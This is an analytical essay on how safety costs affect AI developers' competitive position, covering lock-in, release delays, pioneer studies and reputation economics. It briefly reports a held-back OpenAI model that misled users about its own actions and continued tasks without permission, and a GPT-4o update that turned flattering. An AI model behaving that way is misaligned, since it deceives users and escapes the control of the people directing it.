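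The dispute is now before an appeals court. Google objected to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI and asked for a delay (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). Mehta refused in May because the sharing was still months away, but Google can ask again before any rival gets access (MLex, 2026). The Justice Department and a group of states have also appealed because they consider the remedies too weak. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google maintains that it won by offering a better product. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

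### How AI models learn from users

Search engines and language models learn from different data. In pretraining, a language model learns mostly from public web pages. According to the District Court's 2025 ruling, Google considered adding its search data when it pretrained Gemini but decided the benefit did not justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies did not pretrain on such data either. Google does use some search data later, to train a model that writes the AI summaries above its search results, but the government did not establish what kind of data this is or how much it helps.

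Mehta therefore did not order Google to share the data it uses to train AI models. He found no evidence that Google's lead in search had made its AI products better than those of its rivals. He also considered AI far more competitive than search, with many new entrants and plenty of capital. He let Google keep paying for defaults partly because, in his view, AI companies were better placed to compete with it than almost any search company had been in decades.

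A developer with few users also has other sources of data. It can license text, pay experts to write and grade answers, or have an existing model generate synthetic examples. In reinforcement learning, a model can train on programming and mathematics problems that software checks. All of these require money and compute, so for AI, having fewer users may matter more because of the lost revenue than because of the lost data.

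User data is most clearly useful when people give immediate feedback on a narrow task. Cursor, a coding tool that suggests the next few lines of a program, handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025 and learned from which suggestions programmers accepted, much as a search engine learns from clicks. That September, the company reported that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

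Even here, losing a few users might do little harm. Suppose each update requires 10 million examples. Cursor would collect them in 36 minutes, and a rival with a tenth of its traffic would need six hours. If Cursor lost 2 percent of its users, it would need less than one extra minute. A larger company would have a more lasting advantage with unusual programming languages and rare errors, as Google does with rare queries.

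Feedback from conversations is harder to use, because people may approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, with an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later said the changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. A careful developer might give such ratings less weight, which could make its chatbot less popular in the short run but would hardly make its models less capable.

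Much of the most valuable use also produces little training data. Under terms published in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on business customers' data unless the customer agreed. Companies do not want their code or contracts in a model that their competitors use. In August 2025 Anthropic started asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but it exempted business customers. Anthropic probably earns most of its revenue from businesses, so much of its growth may have increased its revenue without adding much training data. Developers can still learn from businesses in other ways, for instance by asking them which tasks fail.

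The chatbot market offers a rough test of data feedback. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Google's Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app 140 million. Yet Google's best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026. This suggests that conversations are less valuable to a language model than clicks are to a search engine, although the usage estimates do not cover all business use and OpenAI might have done worse without its users' data.

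Search data can still help AI models indirectly. Language models are weak on recent events and obscure facts, so many look up web pages before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that a bit more than half of what its users want depends on rare queries. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results, but Google declined. After problems with the quality of other suppliers' results, OpenAI began to build its own index. Google's decades of click data may give Gemini an advantage over ChatGPT and Claude on such questions. Additional safety spending by OpenAI or Anthropic would widen that advantage only if it left them unable to pay for good search results.

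## Switching costs and customer lock-in

Most of the calculations so far assume that customers move freely to whichever model they prefer. In practice, they often face switching costs, which are the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing suppliers. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains that these costs arise whenever a customer has invested in something that works only with the current seller and would have to repeat the investment for a new one.

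An AI customer's investment in one supplier can take several forms. A company that has built and tested its software around one model would have to adapt and retest it for another. Prepaid credits and multi-year agreements also tie customers to a supplier. Staff who know how to get good work out of one assistant would have to learn another, and some people become fond of a model. Fondness can matter even for trivial products. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) cites an estimate that households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand.

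Farrell and Klemperer also point out that customers incur learning costs only once. A company that has learned to use two AI models can switch between them without relearning either, but if switching requires setting up a new contract or reloading its data, it must repeat that work each time.

### Bargains followed by rip-offs

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey has two identical developers, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs either developer $100 a year, and switching developers costs the customer $30. In the second year, the developer that already has the customer can charge up to $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would also cost the customer $130 in total. Both developers foresee this, so each is willing to lose $30 in the first year to win the customer, and competition pushes the first-year price down to $70. The customer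 pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

Suppose safety work makes one developer's product worth $2 a year less to the customer. If the customer already uses that product, the careful developer can keep him by charging $128, which reduces its profit from $30 to $28. By cutting its price further, it could keep him even if the rival's product were worth $29 more. If the customer has not yet chosen a product, the rival can offer him a deal that the careful developer could match only by losing $4 over the two years. Real customers' tastes differ, so the careful developer would lose only some of them.

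Because the switching cost keeps every customer in place, the careful developer's sales do not show that its product is worse. The switching cost also prolongs the quality gap's effects on the market, since customers who chose the worse product stay with it. It protects the careful developer less if the rival's advantage lasts. A customer who expects to benefit for ten years will pay $30 to switch if the rival's product is worth more than $3 a year extra to them. But the leading AI model often changes within months, so few customers can count on ten years of benefit.

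Switching costs can also make market shares more equal. If a firm has to charge everyone the same price, a large base of captive customers tempts it to keep that price high. Smaller rivals can then undercut it and win most of the new customers. Farrell and Klemperer call this the fat-cat effect, and it works against the compounding of small gaps. The effect should be weaker for large corporate customers, who negotiate their own prices. Anthropic is not yet keeping its prices high to exploit captive customers. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at 20 percent less than the version it replaced.

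### Why AI developers want captive customers

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that developers cannot earn back their investment by selling inference, the work of answering customers' requests. They start from the Bertrand paradox, in which firms that sell identical products and can change prices freely undercut one another until the price equals the marginal cost, which here is the cost of serving one more request.

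Narayanan and Kapur think AI comes unusually close to these conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform similarly, have similar costs and can serve customers almost anywhere. Competition from slightly weaker models makes it hard for the three companies to keep prices high together. Customers can also switch suppliers with little effort by using routers, which are programs that send each request to a chosen model.

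If AI developers sell identical products and customers can switch freely, even a tiny safety cost can lose a developer all its customers. Suppose a rival can serve a request for $1.00, and safeguards raise the careful developer's cost to $1.01. The rival can then charge just under $1.01, which the careful developer can't match without losing money.

Prices near marginal cost would also leave little money for chips. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that investment over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, they would need $16 to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP. Airlines, which also sell a costly and nearly interchangeable service, typically earn net margins of 2 to 4 percent. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75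 percent or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave.

Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect developers to move "up the stack", from selling access to models to selling products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, agents that work inside a company's own systems, and help in redesigning the company's work. The top layer is "digital workers". Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first from a major developer. If such an agent works with every team, it could pick up so much unwritten knowledge that replacing the agent would be impractical. The table lists the barriers, or moats, that could then protect a developer, along with Narayanan and Kapur's doubts about them.

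| Moat | What keeps customers | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents and custom workflows build up around the product | Much of the data sits in other companies' systems, and open standards could make the software that coordinates agents easy to replace |
| Ecosystem | Other companies build products on the platform | OpenAI's GPT store failed, and Claude's plugins tie few customers |
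| Commercial | Multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and bundles | Buyers can demand portability, regulators can easily see restrictive contracts, and only companies like Google and Microsoft can bundle AI with office software |
| Behavioural | Staff lose old skills and learn one product, users grow attached, or buyers rely on trust because they cannot check quality | Nobody understands attachment to AI well, and the argument about trust is speculative |

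Developers could earn more from locked-in customers by charging for results instead of tokens, but results are hard to measure. If a developer charged a business for each customer complaint resolved, the business could combine several problems into one complaint, and the developer could close complaints without solving the problems.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that models are nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with the premium that programmers pay for Anthropic's models. Narayanan and Kapur also discuss an objection from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects scarce compute to keep gross margins high. They reply that new data centres and better algorithms will end the shortage. While the shortage lasts, it also limits how many customers a rival can take from a careful developer.

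Others doubt that developers will be able to lock customers in. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that companies increasingly put routers and other intermediate software between their applications and the models, which may make switching cheaper over time. It expects lock-in to remain where a product depends on one model's special features or on fine-tuning (further training on a company's own examples). *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard, makes it easier to connect different models to the same tools, but an agent's stored memory is still expensive to move, so switching costs can rise even as token prices fall.

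### What ties business customers

In October 2026 VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Marshall reports that 47 percent said yes. Of those, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month, while 13 percent found the switch almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55 percent, and the rest had to rework the application or return to the old model.

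These costs do not necessarily tie a company to one developer, because it may also face them when it upgrades to that developer's next model. PayPal told VentureBeat that it now fine-tunes less because it has to repeat the work with every new model. If moving to a rival's model takes six weeks of engineering and moving to the current supplier's next model takes five, only the extra week discourages the customer from switching. Each upgrade is then a chance to choose a new supplier, although a company can put off all this work by keeping its old model.

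Switching costs include testing other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that the expense of this testing may explain why older models keep users even on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy.

Moving a long conversation to another developer is a smaller obstacle than the price of the first request suggests. Developers often keep a processed copy of earlier text, called a cache, so that they do not have to process the text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that had a 100,000-token history in its cache with a Qwen model that did not. The first request to Qwen cost about 25 times as much as another request to DeepSeek. But when neither had the text in its cache, Qwen charged 44 percent less than DeepSeek, so a customer who switches loses only the value of the stored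 copy.

Agents could tie customers more closely to a developer, because a company that uses many of them needs software, called an agent platform, to decide which agent runs when, what it may access and what happens if it fails. In VentureBeat's August survey, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If OpenAI's platform is harder to leave, Anthropic could have a better model and still lose the business built around that model.

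The samples are too small and unrepresentative to support much more than that possibility. The survey had 169 qualified respondents, who chose to take part. Even with random sampling, Anthropic's 38 percent could easily have been anywhere from 24 to 52 percent. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the 107 companies in an earlier wave used Microsoft's platform. In August only 31 companies used it, fewer than a fifth. Microsoft is unlikely to have lost so many customers so quickly, so the two waves probably reached very different companies.

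The earlier wave also found little commitment to a single supplier. The median company ran three agent platforms, 85 percent ran at least two, and about two thirds planned to change platforms within a year. Using several competing suppliers at once, known as multi-homing, makes it easier to move work when one falls behind. Plans to change are weaker evidence than actual changes, and a company may add a platform without dropping the old one. In the August survey, only 16 percent named lock-in as their main concern about letting a model developer control their agents. It ranked fourth, behind concerns such as inflexibility across models and tools.

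Bundling may be harder for an independent developer to overcome. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace, so the AI seems to cost the customer nothing extra. Narayanan and Kapur add that both companies can sell their assistants when customers renew software they already use. If a separate assistant costs $20 a month, it has to be worth $20 a month more than the one that seems free. Safety work that made the separate assistant worth 20 cents less would matter little next to that $20. Google could probably make Gemini slightly worse for the sake of safety and lose few Workspace customers.

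### Chat histories and attachment to GPT-4o

Consumers often use several chatbots. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had an average of 2.8 each, although the sample was unusually interested in technology. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that conversation histories and personal settings do not move easily between developers. But a person can keep an old history with one chatbot and start new conversations with another. Businesses can also leave if the savings are large enough. The DeepSeek paper mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

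Emotional ties are less familiar in software. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common attachment or reliance was among ChatGPT's users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost model rather than a judgement that GPT-5 was less capable. If so, benchmark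 scores would not have predicted which users wanted to stay with GPT-4o.

This kind of attachment does not reliably benefit the developer, because people grow attached to a model rather than to the company that sells it. Once OpenAI removed GPT-4o, those users had less reason to stay with ChatGPT, and one of them wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." Attachment can also conflict with safety. Wu notes that OpenAI counted a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A careful developer that discourages such reliance gives up a switching cost that a less careful rival can keep, even if both models are equally capable.

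### Safety costs before and after customers commit

A safety cost does the most commercial damage while customers are still choosing between developers. Many still are, because the market is growing so fast. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rate grew fourfold in 2025, so at least three quarters of it was new spending by the end of the year. Some of that spending came from existing customers who already found it hard to switch, but much of it was probably open to competition.

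As growth slows, more revenue will come from customers who have already committed. Suppose a quarter of a developer's customers reconsider each year, and 4 percent of those leave because its model is slightly worse. The developer loses 1 percent of its customers in the first year and about 3 percent after five years, and the loss approaches 4 percent as everyone gets a chance to reconsider. Lock-in delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. In the first year, revenue falls only a quarter as much as it would if all customers were free to leave at once, so a loop gain of 0.6 would drop to 0.15. This gives the careful developer time to improve its model before most customers compare it with a rival's.

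A developer whose customers can't easily leave can afford more safety work, but it may have less reason to do it. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this problem in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A customer monitors an AI system for harm partly because evidence of harm helps the customer get compensation or credibly threaten to leave. If leaving is expensive, evidence is less useful, so the customer monitors less. Regulators then have less evidence with which to penalise the developer, and the developer does less to prevent harm.

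In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 60 percent if the developer does nothing. The developer reduces this to 37 percent when switching costs are high and to 27 percent when they are low. Adding independent audits to low switching costs reduces it to zero, because the developer can no longer count on a lack of evidence. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible for harms that customers suffer and can detect. It applies less well to attacks on strangers, because even customers who could easily switch developers have little reason to look for such attacks.

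Lock-in could also encourage safety investment by giving a developer more bargaining power. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI developer that negotiates fees with competing companies that use its model. Safety training saves those companies money by preventing everyday accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The developer receives only part of that benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. If captive customers strengthened its bargaining position, it could keep more of the benefit and would have more reason to invest. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the benefit of safety goes to people outside the negotiations.

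## Whether a delayed release becomes a permanent loss

A developer can also delay the release of a finished model to run more safety tests. The model may be just as good when it comes out, but some customers will have chosen a rival by then. The delay does the most harm during an early market window, when many customers choose a supplier, because they are hard to win over afterwards.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). How much a developer loses from a delay of that length depends mostly on how customers behave afterwards.

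### How a six-week delay could play out

Suppose two equally good developers each have half of a market that quadruples every year, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rate did in 2025. The market grows by 17 percent in six weeks. If a delay leaves one developer with nothing new to offer during those six weeks, and its rival wins every new customer, the delayed developer's share falls from 50 to 43 percent.

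| How customers behave after the delay | Share when the delay ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compares the two models afresh | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody switches, and new customers split evenly | 43% | 48% | 49.5% |
| Nobody switches, and new customers split in proportion to existing shares | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Nobody switches, and a seller with twice as many customers attracts four times as many new ones | 43% | 27% | 9% |

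If everyone compares the models afresh, the developer loses only six weeks of new sales. If nobody ever switches, it permanently loses the customers it missed in those weeks, but they soon become a small part of a growing market. If the market had stopped growing when the delay ended, the developer's share would have stayed at 43 percent.

In a growing market, a loss of share stays constant only if new customers copy existing ones, for instance by asking colleagues what they use. For the loss to grow, either new customers must favour the larger seller more than in proportion to its size, or feedback through revenue or research must widen the gap faster than catch-up narrows it.

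### What happened to market pioneers

Marketing researchers have long studied whether pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, keep their lead. *First Movers Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways a pioneer can gain an advantage: staying ahead in technology, taking scarce resources before others arrive, and winning customers who then find it costly to switch. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) count network effects as a fourth and stress that none is automatic.

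Followers have advantages too, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and copy its product. One study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent. Pioneers are easiest to overtake when technology improves quickly and customers agree on what counts as better. Both are largely true of AI models. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* tested a similar idea in 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology.

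Early studies nevertheless found that pioneers did very well, averaging a market share of about 30 percent. Golder and Tellis (1993) explain in *Pioneer Advantage* why those figures were too high. The main databases covered only companies that had survived, and they relied on what those companies said about themselves. In one database, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers. Once a true pioneer has failed and people have forgotten it, a successful later entrant can easily come to believe that it was first.

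To avoid this bias, Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books written while each market was new. Howard Johnson's, for example, was a pioneer of restaurant franchising, and the press of the 1960s called it, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

Golder and Tellis calculated results for 36 of the categories and compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

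| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share, counting failures as zero | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures nearly doubles the apparent reward for being first. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but five years in markets that began after the Second World War.

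The comparison does not show that entering late is safe, because Golder and Tellis selected early leaders that had already won a large share and did not track all the late entrants that failed to win one. The results also depend on how they defined each market. They treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, nine years behind 3M, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis chose broad categories because every leader could count as a pioneer in a narrow enough one.

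ChatGPT resembles an early leader more than a pioneer. Americans could already talk to Meta's BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, but few did. If Golder and Tellis are right, being ready when demand takes off matters more than releasing the first chatbot or agent. But their evidence concerns delays of years, and markets now move faster. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a finding that the average time before a competitor entered a new market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years by 1967–86.

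Order of entry can matter even where copying is easy. Among money market funds, the first fund of its kind had an average market share of 29 percent, the second 19 percent and the third 6 percent. Some of this gap may reflect skill, because better companies may also be quicker. Such advantages tend to fade. Lieberman and Montgomery report that pioneers in one large database were more profitable than their followers for 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterward.

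### Whether a model's first users stay

For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter and looked for loyalty among models' early users. They grouped each model's users into cohorts by month of first use, and counted a user as retained in any later month when that user came back to the model, even after a gap.

Most users left quickly, but a few early cohorts lasted. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model in the fifth month. Later cohorts stayed at much lower rates. GPT-4o mini had only one lasting cohort, from its launch month, July 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had none. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

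Aubakirova and colleagues propose a "Glass Slipper" effect, in which users try each new model on problems that earlier models could not solve. When a model solves one, users build their software around it and have little reason to leave. If so, the first developer to solve a problem would gain a lasting advantage, and a safety delay could give that advantage to a rival.

The researchers could not test this explanation because they could not read users' requests, so they do not know whether earlier models had failed at the same tasks. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, and its loyal users may have stayed because of its price. People who try a model in its first month may also differ from later users, for example by having more urgent work for it. If so, they might have been just as loyal to a model released six weeks later.

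The 40 percent figure could also be too low or too high. OpenRouter makes it easy to change models and attracts people who like to experiment, so ordinary businesses may stay longer. A customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model counted as lost, although he was still Anthropic's customer. On the other hand, the data ended in November 2025, so the researchers could follow few later cohorts for five months. All the authors work for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both businesses have an interest in how investors see this market, and the paper recommends that investors treat loyal cohorts as a sign of lasting success.

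Even if the explanation is right, 60 percent of the users in the best cohorts had left by the fifth month. A developer that loses 1,000 such users to a rival during a delay could compete for about 600 of them again within half a year.

### The chatbots held back in 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it rather than release it, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, as Perrigo recounts in *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. He has since called it "very commercially expensive" and said it probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV.

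Google had also been cautious. It demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not offer the general public a chatbot until March 2023, when it released Bard. The delay was only partly about safety, because Google also worried about its reputation.

Neither company had recovered in consumer chat two years later. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT still had about 85 percent of the US market in December 2024. Google could promote Gemini, Bard's successor, to billions of users of its other products, so a lack of publicity cannot explain Gemini's small share.

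Delay may not be the whole explanation either. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Claude and Bard came out, and Claude 3 surpassed it, by some measures, only in March 2024. For most of that year, ChatGPT's paying users therefore had a better model as well as a familiar product. Claude also might not have been as successful as ChatGPT even if Anthropic had released it first, because a company with 50 employees might have struggled to serve millions of people. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but nobody can check that figure, and Amodei has reason to emphasise what his company gave up for safety.

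The same delay did no obvious lasting harm to Anthropic's sales to businesses, which helped it overtake OpenAI in revenue in 2026. Most business spending on AI came years after ChatGPT's launch. Business customers can also test competing models on their own work, and they have to reconsider their choice whenever they upgrade, while a consumer who is satisfied with ChatGPT may never try anything else. Fortune notes that Claude still lacks ChatGPT's brand recognition, although Anthropic is among the fastest-growing businesses in the world.

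Familiarity can protect a pioneer even when its product is no better. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, in which the first chain kept an advantage although the stores were essentially alike. In consumer chat, there therefore seems to have been a short early period when a company could gain this kind of advantage. Anthropic probably lost part of that market for years by delaying its release a few months, though a better model in 2023 might have won some of it back.

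### Delays and suspensions in 2026

Several developers delayed their work for safety in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic at first saw no need to pause, but then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents with its AI agents.

Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release and turned to future models.

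These pauses probably changed the developers' relative positions by less than their length suggests. If one developer stops for two weeks and its rival for three, the first gains only a week on its rival. Amodei hopes Anthropic's delay will lead other developers to support a broader slowdown, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

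The best evidence on a short absence is the involuntary three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, CFR reported. Use of Fable 5 on Vercel's marketplace recovered when the model returned, but most of the teams then using it were new to it, so Anthropic may have replaced many of its earlier customers rather than won them back. This is consistent with a growing market, where total sales can recover even when individual customers leave. An absence after launch may also do less harm than a late launch, because customers already know what the model can do.

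Investors do not seem to have expected a large permanent loss from Anthropic's six-week delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because the shares had already moved by more than that in their first two weeks of trading, and investors may have welcomed Amodei's proposals for rules that would slow his competitors. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, its growth in 2026 suggests that it could recover from those losses, or that other advantages outweighed them.

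### Delay and the time between releases

The time between frontier releases roughly indicates how long a developer can delay a model before losing its turn in the lead. OpenAI updated GPT-4 about once every 12 weeks. Suppose two developers make equal progress and each release a model every 12 weeks, alternating so that each new model leads for six weeks. If one holds back a finished model for two weeks, that model leads for four weeks instead of six. If it waits six weeks, its rival's newer model comes out on the same day and the delayed model never leads. The developer might then do better to skip the release and work on the next model, as OpenAI did, according to Zeff.

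In both cases the developer loses at most one turn if it continues its research and releases its next model on time. A pause that also stops research is more serious, because it makes every later model late. With a permanent lag of two weeks, the developer leads for four weeks in every 12. With a lag of six weeks, it never leads again unless it catches up or its rival slows down. Losing 31 percent of its compute at 26-fold growth would cause a lag of about six weeks.

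Accounts of Anthropic's delay differ on what it postponed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Nolan and Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, while Johnson describes one in public release and employees' use. A six-week delay in training need not put Anthropic six weeks behind if its researchers keep working. Algorithms are improving sixfold a year, so six more weeks of research could make the postponed training run about 23 percent more efficient. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security, so its research may slow down.

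Repeated waits are harder to recover from than a single one. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next. About five months passed between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, waiting 14 days with each new model would put Anthropic about five weeks further behind each year if its researchers could do nothing useful while waiting. The actual delay should be much smaller, because they could keep using the previous model. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which would set a developer back far more if it adopted the rule alone.

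In sales of models to businesses, a developer therefore seems able to recover from a single delay of two or three weeks, and probably from one of six weeks if its research continues. If the delay lasts several months, the developer could miss two or more turns in the lead and lose the revenue that would have helped pay for its next model.

A new kind of product could create conditions in which even a short delay again does serious harm to a developer's business. If companies start to use AI agents that learn how their staff work and become hard to replace, the months in which they choose their first agents could resemble the months after ChatGPT's launch. A careful developer would then do better to finish its safety tests before demand rises sharply, even if that means releasing a less capable agent.

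## Reputation for reliability as a return to care

Most of the feedbacks described so far make a safety cost grow, but reputation could shrink it. If care leads to fewer failures, a developer with a good record may win cautious customers, and their money can pay for more care.

Suppose care uses 2 percent of a developer's compute in every generation. With a loop gain of 0.6 and no catch-up, the developer ends up 5 percent behind its rival. If its good record also brings in enough revenue to buy 3 percent more compute each generation, it ends up 2.5 percent ahead, because the loop now enlarges an advantage.

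But a record takes time to build. If the extra revenue starts only after three generations, the developer is about 4 percent behind by then but catches up within two more generations. With a loop gain of 1.2, it is 7 percent behind after three generations, and the gap keeps growing despite the extra revenue. If the revenue had started one generation earlier, the developer would eventually have caught up.

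### When cheating on quality does not pay

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, quote Smith and explain how such extra pay can keep sellers honest when no court enforces their promises. They assume that all customers hear about a cheat and never buy from him again. Even then, a seller whose price only covers the cost of good quality loses no profit when customers leave, so buyers expect to be cheated and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check in advance. The price has to be high enough that keeping customers is worth more than deceiving them once.

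Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of an article he published in 1983, calculates the lowest price that is high enough:

price = cost with care + r × (cost with care − cost without care)

Here r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. Suppose serving a customer costs $100 a year with care and $90 without, and r is 10 percent. The price must then be at least $101. At that price, an honest developer earns $1 a year forever, which is worth $11 today, including this year's dollar. A developer that skips the care earns the same $11 this year and nothing afterwards, so honesty earns more at any higher price.

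This assumes that customers find out within a year. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may not detect even after buying the product. If buyers have only some chance of finding out each year, the extra price in his formula has to be divided by that chance.

| Chance per year that buyers find out | Extra price that keeps the developer honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 |
| 10% | $10 |
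| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

Many customers would pay $1 extra for a $100 service, but hardly any would pay $1,000.

Whether a developer stays honest also depends on how much profit it would lose if caught. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's margin, safeguards that added 20 percent to compute costs left 32.8 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue, and dropping them would save 11.2 cents. If the 32.8 cents were all profit, a 3.4 percent chance of discovery each year would be enough to deter cheating. But most of that money pays for research and staff. If only 5 cents are left, the chance has to be 22 percent. A price war like the one Narayanan and Kapur expect would therefore weaken the incentive to be careful, and also make each safety cost harder to bear.

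Even a developer that earns the premium may not outgrow its rivals. A newcomer has no record, so buyers in Shapiro's model pay it only $90, the price of the careless service. The newcomer loses $10 in the first year and earns $1 a year afterwards, an ordinary 10 percent return on that loss. Reputation helps a careful developer get ahead only if the return is higher, for example because rivals cannot easily build a similar record.

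### Failures that customers can and cannot see

The theory applies when customers can observe quality, know who is responsible for a failure, and buy often enough to punish it. The AI market comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for everyday reliability. Customers notice when a service goes down, leaks data or deletes files. Many also buy every day, so a developer that cheats them has little time to profit unless switching costs keep them from leaving. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, provide much of Anthropic's revenue. Companies of that size can test models thoroughly and would hurt a developer badly by leaving.

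Most buyers run too few jobs to notice smaller differences in failure rates. They tend to rely on reputation and trust instead, as Narayanan and Kapur note. This may favour a famous developer over a careful one.

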